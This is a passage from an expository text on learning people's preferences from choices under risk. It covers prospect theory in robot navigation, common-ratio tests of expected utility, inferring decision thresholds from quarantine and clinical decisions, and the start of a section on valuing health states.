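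Judging a recommendation in hindsight keeps the judge's forecast from affecting the rating, but makes the rating depend on luck. This hardly mattered in the simulated shop, where the product list determined whether a purchase was suitable. Suppose that one recommendation works very well nine times out of ten but causes a serious kitchen fire the tenth time, while another is always decent. If a judge sees one simulated outcome of each, the first recommendation wins 90% of the comparisons, and the pairwise comparison model scores it about 2.2 points higher. The lead would be the same if the tenth outcome were only slightly worse than decent, because each comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much.

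## A robot among pedestrians: separating what people value from how they weigh rare events

A delivery robot in a busy hall has to balance its speed against the safety and comfort of the people around it. Developers usually teach it this balance from human comparisons, much as they teach game-playing agents. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar et al., 2026), for example, has people compare complete paths to learn how much weight they give to features such as length and terrain. But each path shown has a known ending, whereas the robot has to act without knowing whether a pedestrian will step aside, stop or walk into it.

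In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, a paper from the same university department, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare forecasts instead. They ask what happens if the person treats small probabilities as larger than they are and the robot assumes she doesn't.

### Seven actions with fifty rollouts each

The experiment takes place in a two-dimensional simulation of corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces, where pedestrians follow a standard model of crowd movement. In some scenes a pedestrian walks straight towards the robot, and in others a group blocks its way. The robot has seven possible actions: go forward, slow down, stop, turn left, turn right, go forward to the left, and go forward to the right.

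Tung and colleagues simulate each action 50 times in each scene. Each simulation, or rollout, produces five numbers: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far the robot made pedestrians deviate from their path, the robot's progress towards the goal, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The score of an outcome $o$ is the weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ contains these five numbers and $\theta$ contains their weights. The true weights, in the same order, are 0.10, −0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.25.

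The 50 rollouts form the forecast for an action, and each has a probability of 2%. This makes the forecast crude for the rarest events. A collision with a true probability of 1% will be missing from about 60% of forecasts and will count as 2% or more in the others.

A computer program plays the user. It chooses between two actions according to the pairwise comparison model, with the difference in value multiplied by a number $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the choices more consistent. One kind of user values an action by its average score:

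$$V_{EU}(A) = \sum_i p_i\,\theta^\top\phi(o_i)$$

The paper calls this expected utility, but it is a special case of expected utility. Since the score is a weighted sum, the average score of the outcomes equals the score of the average outcome. Two collisions are exactly twice as bad as one, and the user does not care how widely the results vary. A risk-averse person like Ana, the shop owner, does not fit this formula, although her choices satisfy expected utility.

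### Cumulative prospect theory

The other kind of user follows cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model of choice that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It transforms both the outcomes and the probabilities. The user first compares each score with a reference point $r$, which separates gains from losses. She then values the difference $x$ as

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\eta} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

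With the usual parameters, doubling a gain multiplies its value by only 1.84. A gain of 100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of 100 has a value of about −129, so the loss matters more than twice as much as the gain.

The second step is probability weighting, which means treating a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is when choosing. Tung and colleagues use a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec:

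$$w(p) = \exp\big(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\big)$$

An exponent of 1 leaves every probability unchanged. Smaller exponents raise low probabilities and lower high ones. With an exponent of 0.69, which the paper uses for losses, a probability of 1% counts as 5.7%, 20% counts as 25%, and 50% counts as 46%.

The user cannot simply apply this formula to each outcome. A rollout's 2% would become 7.7%, and 50 of them would add up to 385%. The theory therefore weights running totals, which is why it is called cumulative. For losses, the user starts with the worst outcome. If an action has a 1% risk of a collision and a 19% risk of a near miss, the collision gets a weight of $w(0.01)$, or 5.7%. The near miss gets $w(0.20) - w(0.01)$, or about 19%, so nearly all the extra weight goes to the collision. For gains, the user starts with the best outcome. If $\pi_i$ is the weight of outcome $i$, the value of the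 action is

$$V_{CPT}(A) = \sum_i \pi_i\, v\big(\theta^\top\phi(o_i) - r\big).$$

Tung and colleagues create two versions of this user:

| Parameter | What it controls | Standard user | Strong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | How fast the value of further gains tapers off | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| $\eta$ | The same for losses | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| $\lambda$ | How much more a loss matters than an equal gain | 2.25 | 3.00 |
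| $\gamma$ | Probability weighting for gains | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| $\delta$ | The same for losses, in place of $\gamma$ | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The numbers for the standard user come from Tversky and Kahneman, but they estimated the last two for a different weighting formula:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}}$$

In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, an exponent of 0.69 turns 1% into 4.0% and 20% into 26%. Using the same exponent in Prelec's formula makes the standard user react more strongly to the rarest losses than Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply. The comparison between learning methods is still valid, but this user is not a typical participant in the 1992 research.

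### How weighting turns into a false value

Suppose a collision is as bad for the user as a 100-second delay, ignoring the exponents $\alpha$ and $\eta$. The robot can go straight ahead with a 1% risk of a collision, or take a detour that is certain to be safe. Because the user treats the 1% risk as 5.7%, she accepts any detour of up to 5.7 seconds.

A robot that assumes average scores must infer from her giving up 5.7 seconds to avoid a 1% risk of collision that she considers a collision as bad as a delay of about 570 seconds. This estimate fits her first choice exactly. When the risk is 20%, though, the robot will expect her to accept a detour of up to 114 seconds, while she would accept only 25. It would therefore make a one-minute detour that she does not want.

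### What the simulation found

Tung and colleagues trained two learners on the choices of each kind of user. One estimated only the weights $\theta$ and assumed that the user averages scores. The other estimated $\theta$ together with the parameters of cumulative prospect theory. They evaluated each learned model by its action regret, which is how much value its choices lost, according to the user's own formula, in scenes not used in training.

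When the user averaged scores, the simpler learner had the lowest regret, because the more complex learner had to estimate parameters it did not need. The more complex learner did substantially better when the user followed cumulative prospect theory. Its regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the simpler learner's stayed higher.

The result is preliminary, as Tung and colleagues say. It rests on five random seeds, and no human participants took part. The simulated users followed the same formulas that the learners fitted, so each learner had the correct model in one of the two cases. Action regret measures which actions the robot picks, and a robot can pick good actions with the wrong weights. Showing that the complex learner separates values from probability weighting would require comparing its estimated collision weight with the true −0.25.

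The simpler learner was also a weak representative of expected utility, since it could not express any aversion to risk. A learner with a curved utility function might have matched part of the prospect-theory user's behaviour without weighting any probability. (Some planners have a fixed aversion to the worst outcomes built in, but this makes the robot cautious without teaching it how cautious its user is.)

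### Experiments with people and robots

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, had already compared the two kinds of model on human choices. They wanted to predict what a person will do next, so that a robot can stay out of the way. Thirty people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They would pay a $500 fine if they ran a red light, or a smaller penalty for returning the car late if they stopped. Most chose to stop whether the light had a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was better on average at 5%. The two models predicted the choices equally well at 95%, but cumulative prospect theory did much better at 5%.

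In the fitted model, part of the caution came from drivers overestimating the chance of a red light. They may also have stopped because running a red light is dangerous and illegal, which the stated payments left out. So if a learner doesn't model probability weighting, the effect of weighting can look like a high value, but adding it can lead the learner to attribute the effect of an omitted value to weighting.

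In a second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower. Kwon and colleagues call this suboptimal, but the unstable tower is worth only 21 points on average, so even a very slightly risk-averse person would prefer the certain 20. Tversky and Kahneman's parameters predict the opposite choice, because they weight the 20% chance of success as if it were about 26%. This gives the unstable tower a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Cumulative prospect theory fitted the choices well because it has enough adjustable parameters to describe many kinds of caution.

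The predictions were nevertheless useful. Ten people then built towers with the real robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot expected this, it reached for the wrong cup less often, the pair finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. To avoid someone's hand, a robot only has to predict where it will go. If it is going to act on her behalf in new situations, it also has to know why she was cautious. (Whether an adviser should copy a person's probability weighting or correct for it is a further question.)

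### Can noise imitate the Allais pattern?

Researchers mostly use lotteries to test whether people violate expected utility. One common test is related to the Allais problem with the numbered tickets. In the 1970s, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with the chances of winning divided by four. This also divides each option's expected utility by four, so anyone who prefers the certain 3,000 should also prefer the 25% chance. But 80% of people chose the certain 3,000 in the first pair, and 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. Economists call this the common-ratio effect.

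Random mistakes can produce part of this shift. Suppose everyone has the same utilities and chooses according to the pairwise comparison model. If 80% choose the safer option in the first pair, its lead in expected utility is about 1.4 points. In the second pair the lead is a quarter of that, about 0.35 points, so only 59% will choose the safer option. The share falls by 21 percentage points even though everyone's underlying preferences satisfy expected utility. But in this model the share cannot fall below half, and in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment it fell to 35%.

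Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, base a stricter test on this, counting a violation only if the majority changes sides. Across 143 experiments from an earlier survey, the share choosing the safer option fell in almost 80%, but the majority changed sides in the expected direction in only 41%, and in the opposite direction in 7%. So noise could explain many of the reported effects, though a substantial number remain.

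The answer also depends on where the noise comes from. Both of the robot's learners use the pairwise comparison model, in which noise affects the total value of a lottery. If people's utilities for the prizes fluctuate instead, each momentary preference satisfies expected utility, so dividing the probabilities by four should not change the shares, and even a small fall that is not due to chance counts against expected utility.

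McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues questioned the effect more fundamentally in 2024. They asked people for the amounts that would make two lotteries equally good, and found no systematic common-ratio effect. They also pointed out that in a mixed population, the majority choice can change from one pair of lotteries to the other even if nobody's real preferences violate expected utility. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both pairs, but choose it every time in the first and only half the time in the second. If everyone else always takes the riskier option, the share choosing the safer one falls from 67% to 33%.

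Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test lenient enough to allow for such populations will hardly ever find a violation. When they simulated people who followed prospect theory, the lenient test detected this in 3 of 10,000 simulations, while their own test detected it in 9,727. They also prove that amounts like those in the 2024 study can be misleading when choices are noisy. These are good reasons not to treat the lenient test's results as evidence for expected utility, but they don't rule out a mixed population in any particular experiment. To rule one out, researchers would need repeated choices by the same people.

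Both sides agree that the results depend on the numbers in the questions. In the 2024 experiments, the majority choice switched in the expected direction in 10% of cases and in the opposite direction in another 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also calculated what a person with moderate probability weighting would choose in 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. She would reverse her choice in only 383, all of which had a certain amount within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. Most choices therefore look the same with and without probability weighting.

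### How much this matters for prediction

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and later between 13 similar pairs. The first set gave each person four opportunities to show an Allais-type reversal in either direction. A quarter of them showed none, 52% showed one or two, and 23% showed three or four. Each question appeared only once, so some of these reversals must be slips. But someone who tossed a coin for every answer would have only a 6% chance of showing none.

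Ellis and Huang then fitted an expected-utility model with a curved utility function to each person's first 13 choices, and it correctly predicted 75% of the later ones. Although most people showed at least one violation, cumulative prospect theory, which allows for violations, did not predict their choices noticeably better, at least with so little data per person. This matches the simulated robot's difficulty with parameters it did not need. However, the questions behind the reversals involved prizes rather than losses, and no probability below 5%, so they are weak evidence of how people treat a 1% risk of a collision.

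How a researcher asks also affects how cautious people appear. People often choose a safe option over a gamble but then name a higher price for the gamble. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) found that people looked more cautious in choices than in prices in 70 to 80% of the experiments in two collections (323 and 424 experiments). Once the researchers allowed for noise and for differences between people, 80 to 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. In the second collection, the same people had made choices and named prices. When the researchers combined both kinds of answer and assumed normally distributed preferences and noise, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. But choices looked more cautious in about half of the groups, and prices in the other half. A robot that learns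 from only one kind of question may therefore overestimate or underestimate its user's caution.

Noise can also have a structure that the pairwise comparison model misses. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues model people as having stable values, seeing those values imprecisely, and making errors when they compare individual features. If most people prefer a trip to Paris to a trip to London with free coffee, adding a London trip without coffee can make the London trip with coffee more popular. The model explains this without any change in values, because the two London trips are easy to compare and the comparison makes the one with coffee look better. The model described human choices of hotels, cars, homes and voting districts better than the Bradley-Terry model did. Those choices did not involve lotteries, but they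 show that an apparent inconsistency need not come from unstable values or probability weighting.

### Which questions separate values from weighting

A robot that asks only about a 1% risk cannot tell whether the user strongly dislikes the collision or gives the 1% too much weight. Asking about the same collision at several probabilities helps. In the detour example, the robot would infer that a collision is as bad as 570 extra seconds of travel when the risk is 1%, but only 125 when it is 20%. A robot that assumes the user chooses by average score cannot fit both answers with one number. However, the same mismatch could arise if the user minds each extra second of a long detour more than the seconds before it. It is safer to keep all the outcomes the same and change only their probabilities, as the common-ratio test does.

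*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that such questions are enough if the user follows expected utility. Suppose the outcomes are a smooth passage with utility 1, a near miss with an unknown utility $m$, and a collision with utility 0. The model's log-odds, the logarithm of how many times she chooses one option for each time she chooses the other, equal the difference in expected utility multiplied by $\beta$. She chooses a certain near miss over an even chance of a smooth passage or a collision 88% of the time, and over an 80% chance of a smooth passage 62% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, which gives two equations:

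$$\beta(m - 0.5) = 2, \qquad \beta(m - 0.8) = 0.5$$

Their solution is $\beta = 5$ and $m = 0.9$. With more outcomes, the robot needs more lotteries, varied enough to give one independent equation for each unknown. Comparisons must also link all the lotteries.

Now suppose the user has the same values but weights the risk of a collision with Prelec's formula. She would choose the near miss 86% and 68% of the time. The same equations then give a value of about 1.01 for $m$, so the near miss would seem slightly better than a smooth passage. The robot can tell from this absurd result that its model is wrong. To estimate the weighting as well, the robot needs choices at more probabilities, including small ones. It also needs questions that combine gains and losses, because if every outcome is a loss, $\lambda$ multiplies the value of both options and has the same effect as a larger $\beta$.

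Pooling many people's answers makes it harder to separate what they value from how they weigh rare events. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) considers lotteries with three prizes. If everyone satisfies expected utility, the frequencies of their choices determine how preferences are distributed in the population, but if people depart from it, different distributions can in general produce the same frequencies. In that case, collecting answers from more people will not help the robot, though questioning one person repeatedly might.

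Most questions do not distinguish the models, so it is important to choose the questions carefully. Ellis and Huang gave an AI system a few of each person's choices and asked it to predict the later ones. With two choices from difficult or Allais-type pairs, the system predicted as well as it did with the person's own written description of their preferences, which led to 71% correct predictions. Two easy choices were less useful.

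*Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* (Aushev, Clarte and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that automatically selects questions to distinguish between rival models. It simulates answers from each model, asks the question on which the models' predictions differ most, and updates the probability of each model after the answer. In most of the tests, which included risky choice, the method took less than a minute, while competing methods took an hour. The participants were simulated, and the method can only choose among the models it is given.

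A robot can also change the scene to ask a better question. *CRED* already does this with single trajectories, for example by replacing grass with gravel to find out whether a person cares about the terrain. A similar method could add pedestrians or widen a corridor until two actions have the collision risks needed for the question. The robot would then have to convey those risks to the person. Kwon and colleagues showed five videos of each tower, which worked for a tower that falls four times out of five. But if an action has a 2% risk of a collision, five videos will show no collision about 90% of the time.

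## Quarantine and emergency care: reading preferences from decisions made under uncertainty

Officials who quarantine travellers and doctors who treat emergencies choose between forecasts every day. An AI system could therefore learn their preferences from these decisions instead of asking them about lotteries. In inverse decision theory, an observer sees a series of yes-or-no decisions, works out the probability that acting was right in each case, and infers how the person trades false alarms against misses. Davies, Swartz and colleagues introduced the idea in the mid-2000s for doctors' treatment decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves when the method succeeds and how many decisions it needs, but uses no human data.

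### From four costs to one threshold

Suppose an official has to decide whether to quarantine a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. Her decision can have four results, and each has a cost to her, in arbitrary units:

| | Traveller is healthy | Traveller is infected |
|---|---|---|
| Let go | 0 | 12 |
| Quarantine | 3 | 3 |

Only two differences in this table affect her choice. Quarantining a healthy traveller costs 3 more than letting him go, which is the price $F$ of a false alarm. Letting an infected traveller go costs 9 more than quarantining him, which is the price $M$ of a miss. If the probability of infection is $q$, quarantine is at least as good as letting him go when

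$$(1-q)\,F \le q\,M, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q \ge \frac{F}{F+M} = c.$$

Here $c$ is 3/12, or 0.25. At a risk of 30%, the average loss is 3.6 if she lets the traveller go and 3 if she quarantines him, so she quarantines him. At 20%, the average loss from letting him go falls to 2.4, so she lets him go.

The number $c$ is the decision threshold from the basement example. Laidlaw and Russell prove that it can replace the whole table if the right decision always has a lower loss than the wrong one. The official will make the same choices if right decisions have zero loss, a false alarm has a loss of $c$ and a miss has a loss of $1-c$. The losses are utilities with the sign reversed, so they already include her attitude to risk.

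The observer doesn't know the table and has to reason backwards from the official's decisions, each of which puts a bound on $c$. If she quarantines a traveller at 30%, her $c$ is at most 0.3, and if she lets another go at 20%, it is above 0.2. A missed case is $(1-c)/c$ times as bad as a needless quarantine, so for her it is between about 2.3 and 4 times as bad. An assistant could now decide for her about a traveller at 10% or 60%, but it would have to ask her about one at 25%.

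### Clear cases and doubtful ones

An official who cares mostly about public health and one who cares mostly about freedom of movement will both release a traveller whom a perfectly accurate test has cleared, and both will quarantine a traveller who is certainly infected. These decisions show only that $c$ lies between 0 and 1, which the observer already knew. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is certain, no method can identify $c$ from any number of decisions. The two officials' decisions begin to differ when a traveller has some symptoms and no test result.

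The proof shows that inferring preferences in this setting requires some uncertainty, for the same reason that a ranking of scenarios could not distinguish Ana from Ben. Researchers had expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer, because the observer then has to model what the person knows.

How fast the observer learns depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. To estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, the observer needs at least one case just below the threshold and one just above it. Let $p_c$ be the density of cases there, so that a strip of width $\epsilon$ on either side contains at least a share $p_c\,\epsilon$ of all cases. The chance that $m$ cases all fall outside one of these strips is at most $e^{-m p_c \epsilon}$. If the observer accepts a total chance of failure $\delta$, half of it for each strip, the number of decisions that is enough is

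$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}.$$

If the travellers' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ is 1. Estimating the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes 74 decisions, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 369. If most travellers are clearly healthy or clearly ill and only a tenth as many are near the threshold, an estimate within 0.05 takes 738 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell show that no method that only observes decisions can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

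A rough estimate of the official's threshold, $c$, is often good enough. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about probabilities, noting that a doctor choosing between two treatments needs to know only which side of the threshold the probability of illness falls on, not its precise value. Suppose the assistant uses 0.30 when the official's $c$ is 0.25. It errs only on travellers whose risk falls between the two figures, and each error does little harm because she is nearly indifferent about them. If cases are evenly spread, the total loss is equivalent to about one needless quarantine for every 200 travellers. With a tenth as many doubtful cases, it is one for every 2,000. The threshold is therefore hardest to learn when doubtful cases are rare, which is also when an error in it matters least. This holds only while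 the cases stay similar. If most travellers in a new outbreak had a risk of 28%, the assistant would be wrong about most of them.

How long people keep gathering evidence also indicates their preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers a decision-maker who incurs a penalty for each new observation and stops when she is sure enough. By watching her in several settings where mistakes carry different penalties, an observer can infer how bad a mistake is for her relative to making another observation. The observer also needs to know her average penalty for waiting in each setting. For example, an official who orders a third test before releasing a traveller must think that missing an infection is much worse than a delay.

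### Doctors who overlook some of the evidence

Decision-makers rarely use all the information in front of them. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose the risk is 30% given these two readings but 5% given the full record, which includes a normal heart tracing. If the doctor treats the patient, an observer who assumes she used the full record will conclude that her $c$ is at most 0.05, which makes a miss at least 19 times as bad as a needless treatment. An observer who knows she used just the two readings will conclude only that $c$ is at most 0.3.

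In this first model of imperfect decisions, the observer knows which evidence the doctor uses. It recalculates each probability from that evidence alone, then applies the same method and sample-size formula as before. The assistant can then apply her threshold to probabilities calculated from the full record and make better decisions than she does, by her own standards, whereas a system that imitated her would ignore the same evidence she does.

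In the second model, the observer doesn't know which findings the doctor ignores or gives too much weight, and has to infer this together with $c$. This takes many more decisions. Halving the error can take four times as many, compared with twice as many for a perfect decision-maker. The proof also needs a technical condition to rule out cases in which two combinations of threshold and weighting of findings produce nearly the same decisions. If the doctor relies on only a few findings, the number of decisions needed grows slowly with the length of the record.

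Both models assume that she makes the best use of whatever she looks at. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if we assume only that her decisions are close to the best ones, $c$ can remain unidentified even with unlimited data. When she may be slightly wrong in any way, a range of thresholds will fit whatever she does.

### Different thresholds for different patients

The observer can also estimate a separate threshold for each group of patients. If a doctor treats insured patients at a 15% chance of illness and uninsured ones at 30%, she requires stronger evidence to treat the uninsured. Laidlaw and Russell connect this with group calibration, a standard fairness criterion. It requires the doctor's decisions to follow from a score for which patients with equal scores are equally likely to be ill, whatever their group. The criterion is met if the thresholds are equal and violated if they differ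 and any patient's chance of illness falls between them.

Simply comparing how often treated patients in each group turn out to have had a heart attack can mislead. Suppose the doctor treats everyone whose risk is above 20%, and that the insured patients she treats mostly have a risk of about 25%, while the uninsured, who come to hospital later, have a risk of about 60%. A larger share of the treated uninsured patients will turn out to have had a heart attack. It will look as if she needed stronger evidence before treating them, although she used the same threshold for everybody. Inverse decision theory avoids this error because it uses her decisions about patients near the threshold instead of the average patient.

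A difference in thresholds does not prove discrimination. The treatment may be more dangerous for one group, so a false alarm would do more harm in that group. Or the doctor may value both groups equally but misjudge how common heart attacks are in one of them.

### Asking instead of watching

An observer who only watches has to wait for doubtful cases. In performance-metric elicitation, the observer instead asks an expert to compare whole decision rules by their error rates. Suppose that, among 1,000 travellers, rule A misses 5 infected people and quarantines 100 healthy ones, while rule B misses 10 and quarantines 80. An expert who chooses A accepts 20 more needless quarantines to prevent 5 misses, so she considers a miss at least four times as bad as a needless quarantine, and $c$ is at most 0.2. The observer does not have to guess what she believes about any traveller, because he gives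 her the number of errors under each rule.

In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023) object that people find such tables hard to compare and are better at deciding individual cases. In their method, the computer selects the cases. The threshold could initially be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the computer first shows the doctor a patient with a risk of 50%. If she would treat, the threshold is below 0.5, and the next patient has a risk of 25%. Each answer halves the remaining range. Robertson and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy if the doctor answers every question according to her threshold.

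They describe the saving as exponential. Four answers locate the threshold to within 0.05 and six to within 0.01, compared with 74 and 369 decisions under the formula for passive observation. This requires that the answers be perfect and that patients be available at any risk level the computer selects.

If the doctor makes mistakes, the computer cannot discard half the range after one answer. If it assumes each answer is correct with probability 75%, a "yes" at a forecast of 50% raises the probability that her threshold is below 50% from one half to three quarters. The error still shrinks exponentially as long as she is equally reliable on every question. But people are usually least reliable about cases near their threshold, which are the ones the computer selects. It then has to repeat questions and take a majority vote, and Robertson and colleagues' guarantee for this case is much weaker.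 The exponential saving therefore applies to consistent experts, and the saving is probably smaller with hesitant ones.

Their simulations suggest that choosing the cases still helps. They used records of 569 breast tumours and simulated doctors who looked at 15, 25 or all 30 recorded features. After 15 answers, the estimated threshold was off by an average of 0.17 to 0.19 with passive observation and 0.05 to 0.06 with the cooperative method. After 30 answers, the errors were hardly smaller with either method. The measurements in this dataset separate benign from malignant tumours well, so there are probably few doubtful cases to observe or select.

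The computer can use the same method to question a group of doctors and find their median threshold, or another point in the distribution. The answers alone don't show whether they came from several consistent doctors who disagree with each other or from a single doctor who wavers.

Answers can also come to reflect what the doctor thinks she should do rather than what she would do. Suppose she thinks 25% is the right threshold but in practice treats half of her patients at 20%. A computer looking for the point at which she treats half of them will learn 20%. If she realises this, she may refuse treatment to the imaginary patients between 20% and 25% so that it learns 25%.

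### How a difference in belief looks like a difference in preference

All these calculations assume that the person and the observer assign the same probability to each case. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to write the official's rule in terms of odds, the probability of infection divided by the probability of no infection. She quarantines a traveller when

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{M}{F} \ge 1.$$

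Suppose her odds are always $k$ times the observer's, as they would be if she had a different idea of how common the disease is but interpreted symptoms in the same way. In the observer's terms, her rule is then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot k\,\frac{M}{F} \ge 1.$$

The official's decisions depend only on the product of $k$ and $M/F$. If she puts the odds of infection at twice the observer's estimate, she will behave exactly as she would if she accepted that estimate but thought a miss was twice as bad.

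The official with a threshold of 0.25 considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm. If the odds she assigns are a third of the observer's, she will start to quarantine people when the observer's forecast reaches 50%, because she then believes the risk is 25%. An observer who overlooks this difference will infer that her threshold is 0.5 and that she considers misses and false alarms equally bad.

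| Observer's forecast | Her belief | Her decision | Prediction with $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% | Let go | Let go |
| 50% | 25% | Quarantine | Quarantine |
| 70% | 44% | Quarantine | Quarantine |

The wrong threshold predicts every decision correctly, so more data of the same kind will not reveal the error. If the health authority then publishes new infection figures and she corrects her estimates to match the observer's forecast, she will want to quarantine a traveller at 30%, but an assistant with a threshold of 0.5 will let the traveller go.

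Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, found the same ambiguity in an everyday setting. A woman takes a long route through a neighbourhood and ends up at a vegetarian café. She may have chosen the route to avoid passing a tempting doughnut shop. But the area also has a noodle shop, which is closed today. If she thought it was open, she may have been on her way there, in which case she prefers noodles. If she knew it was closed, her walk is not evidence of how much she likes noodles.

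Evans and colleagues' algorithm assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and random error, according to how well the combination explains the walk. This prevents the observer from drawing one confident conclusion from ambiguous data. The algorithm cannot distinguish between explanations that fit the data equally well, as in the official's case, where the answer would depend on what the observer initially assumed about her beliefs.

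The observer may also be wrong. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that women assessing their own risk of breast cancer may know relevant facts that the guidelines for preventive treatment leave out. Doctors also see things at the bedside that never reach the record. Suppose the record puts a group of patients at 10%, but one in five of them looks grey and sweaty and has a risk of 40%, while the rest have a risk of 2.5%. A doctor with a threshold of 0.2 treats the high-risk patients and sends the others home. The observer sees her treat a fifth of these apparently identical patients and wrongly concludes that she is inconsistent. Laidlaw and Russell's models do not cover this case, because their doctors may know less than the observer but never more.

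Even without private knowledge, the observer needs its own probabilities. Laidlaw and Russell assume that it knows them exactly, but they concede that this is rarely true in practice and refer to standard statistical methods for estimating them. Estimation can be difficult because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the truth. For example, a traveller in quarantine gets tested, but one who goes home may never find out whether he was infected.

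The third assumption is that people maximize expected utility, and yes-or-no decisions make it hard to tell when they don't. If a doctor gives too much weight to a small risk of a miss, the observer will think she minds misses more than she does, just as the robot misjudged its user's dislike of collisions. The robot could detect its mistake by comparing choices at several probabilities, but the doctor's decisions still switch at a single probability, so they look consistent with expected utility.

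### Measuring the belief separately

The obvious remedy is to ask people for their beliefs as well as observing their decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) applies this to language models. It asks the model for the probability of each outcome, records its decisions, and estimates the costs that best explain those decisions given the probabilities. It then checks how many of the decisions match those implied by the estimated costs. The model is also asked to state the costs it would use, so researchers can compare its stated preferences with those inferred from its behaviour.

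This works only if the stated belief is the one behind the decision. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small language models on 200 cases from 20 fields, including medicine and finance. They first asked for a probability based on the evidence alone. They then presented the same evidence, said how bad each kind of error would be, and asked for a probability and a decision. When the models were not told to reason step by step, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it gave in the same answer. The probabilities also moved when the models were told how bad the errors would be, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation.

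If a model gives a probability of 20% at first and 40% once the prompt includes the stakes, an observer who uses the first figure will misjudge its decision threshold, even if its decision is sensible given the second. Asking for the probability again at the moment of decision would reveal the change. The models tested were small, and Yamin and colleagues cite research in which the most capable models were fairly coherent. After training, three of the six models made decisions that contradicted their stated probability in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. These results don't show whether people's beliefs shift in the same way when the stakes change.

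The same study also tested whether models can detect when they lack the costs needed to set the threshold. In this second test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half of the cases. Before training, and without step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified which costs were present or missing in 11 to 43% of all cases. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models. A model that detects a missing cost can report the probability and request the cost instead of guessing what the user wants.

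A model of human doctors also has to account for their skill. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models doctors deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic before a test result arrives. Each prescription harms society by contributing to antibiotic resistance, while waiting harms only patients who have a bacterial infection. If waiting harms such a patient five times as much as a prescription harms society, the doctor should prescribe when the probability of infection is at least 20%. Doctors also differ in how well they can judge from an examination who has an infection. In the model, a less skilled doctor is more likely to prescribe than a skilled colleague who weighs the two harms in the same way. An observer who ignores skill would conclude that the less skilled doctor cares less about resistance, and might try to change her priorities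 rather than give her the faster test she needs. The model assumes that doctors know how skilled they are, so inferences about an overconfident doctor's preferences could still be wrong.

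## Valuing health: from judgements about certain outcomes to choices between risky treatments

A decision threshold is enough for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a possible heart attack. But a patient choosing between treatments may end up in any of several states of health, and a doctor or AI system advising her needs to know how good each would be for her. Health economists usually put full health at 1 and death at 0, and ask people hypothetical questions to find the numbers in between. The two standard questions are the time trade-off, which compares certain lifetimes, and the standard gamble, which compares a certain state of health with a risk of death.

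### One illness with two scores

Suppose Clara has severe back pain and expects to live with it for another ten years. In the time trade-off, an interviewer asks whether she would rather have those ten years or nine years in full health, then eight, and so on until she finds the two equally good. If that point is seven years, her condition scores 7/10, or 0.70.

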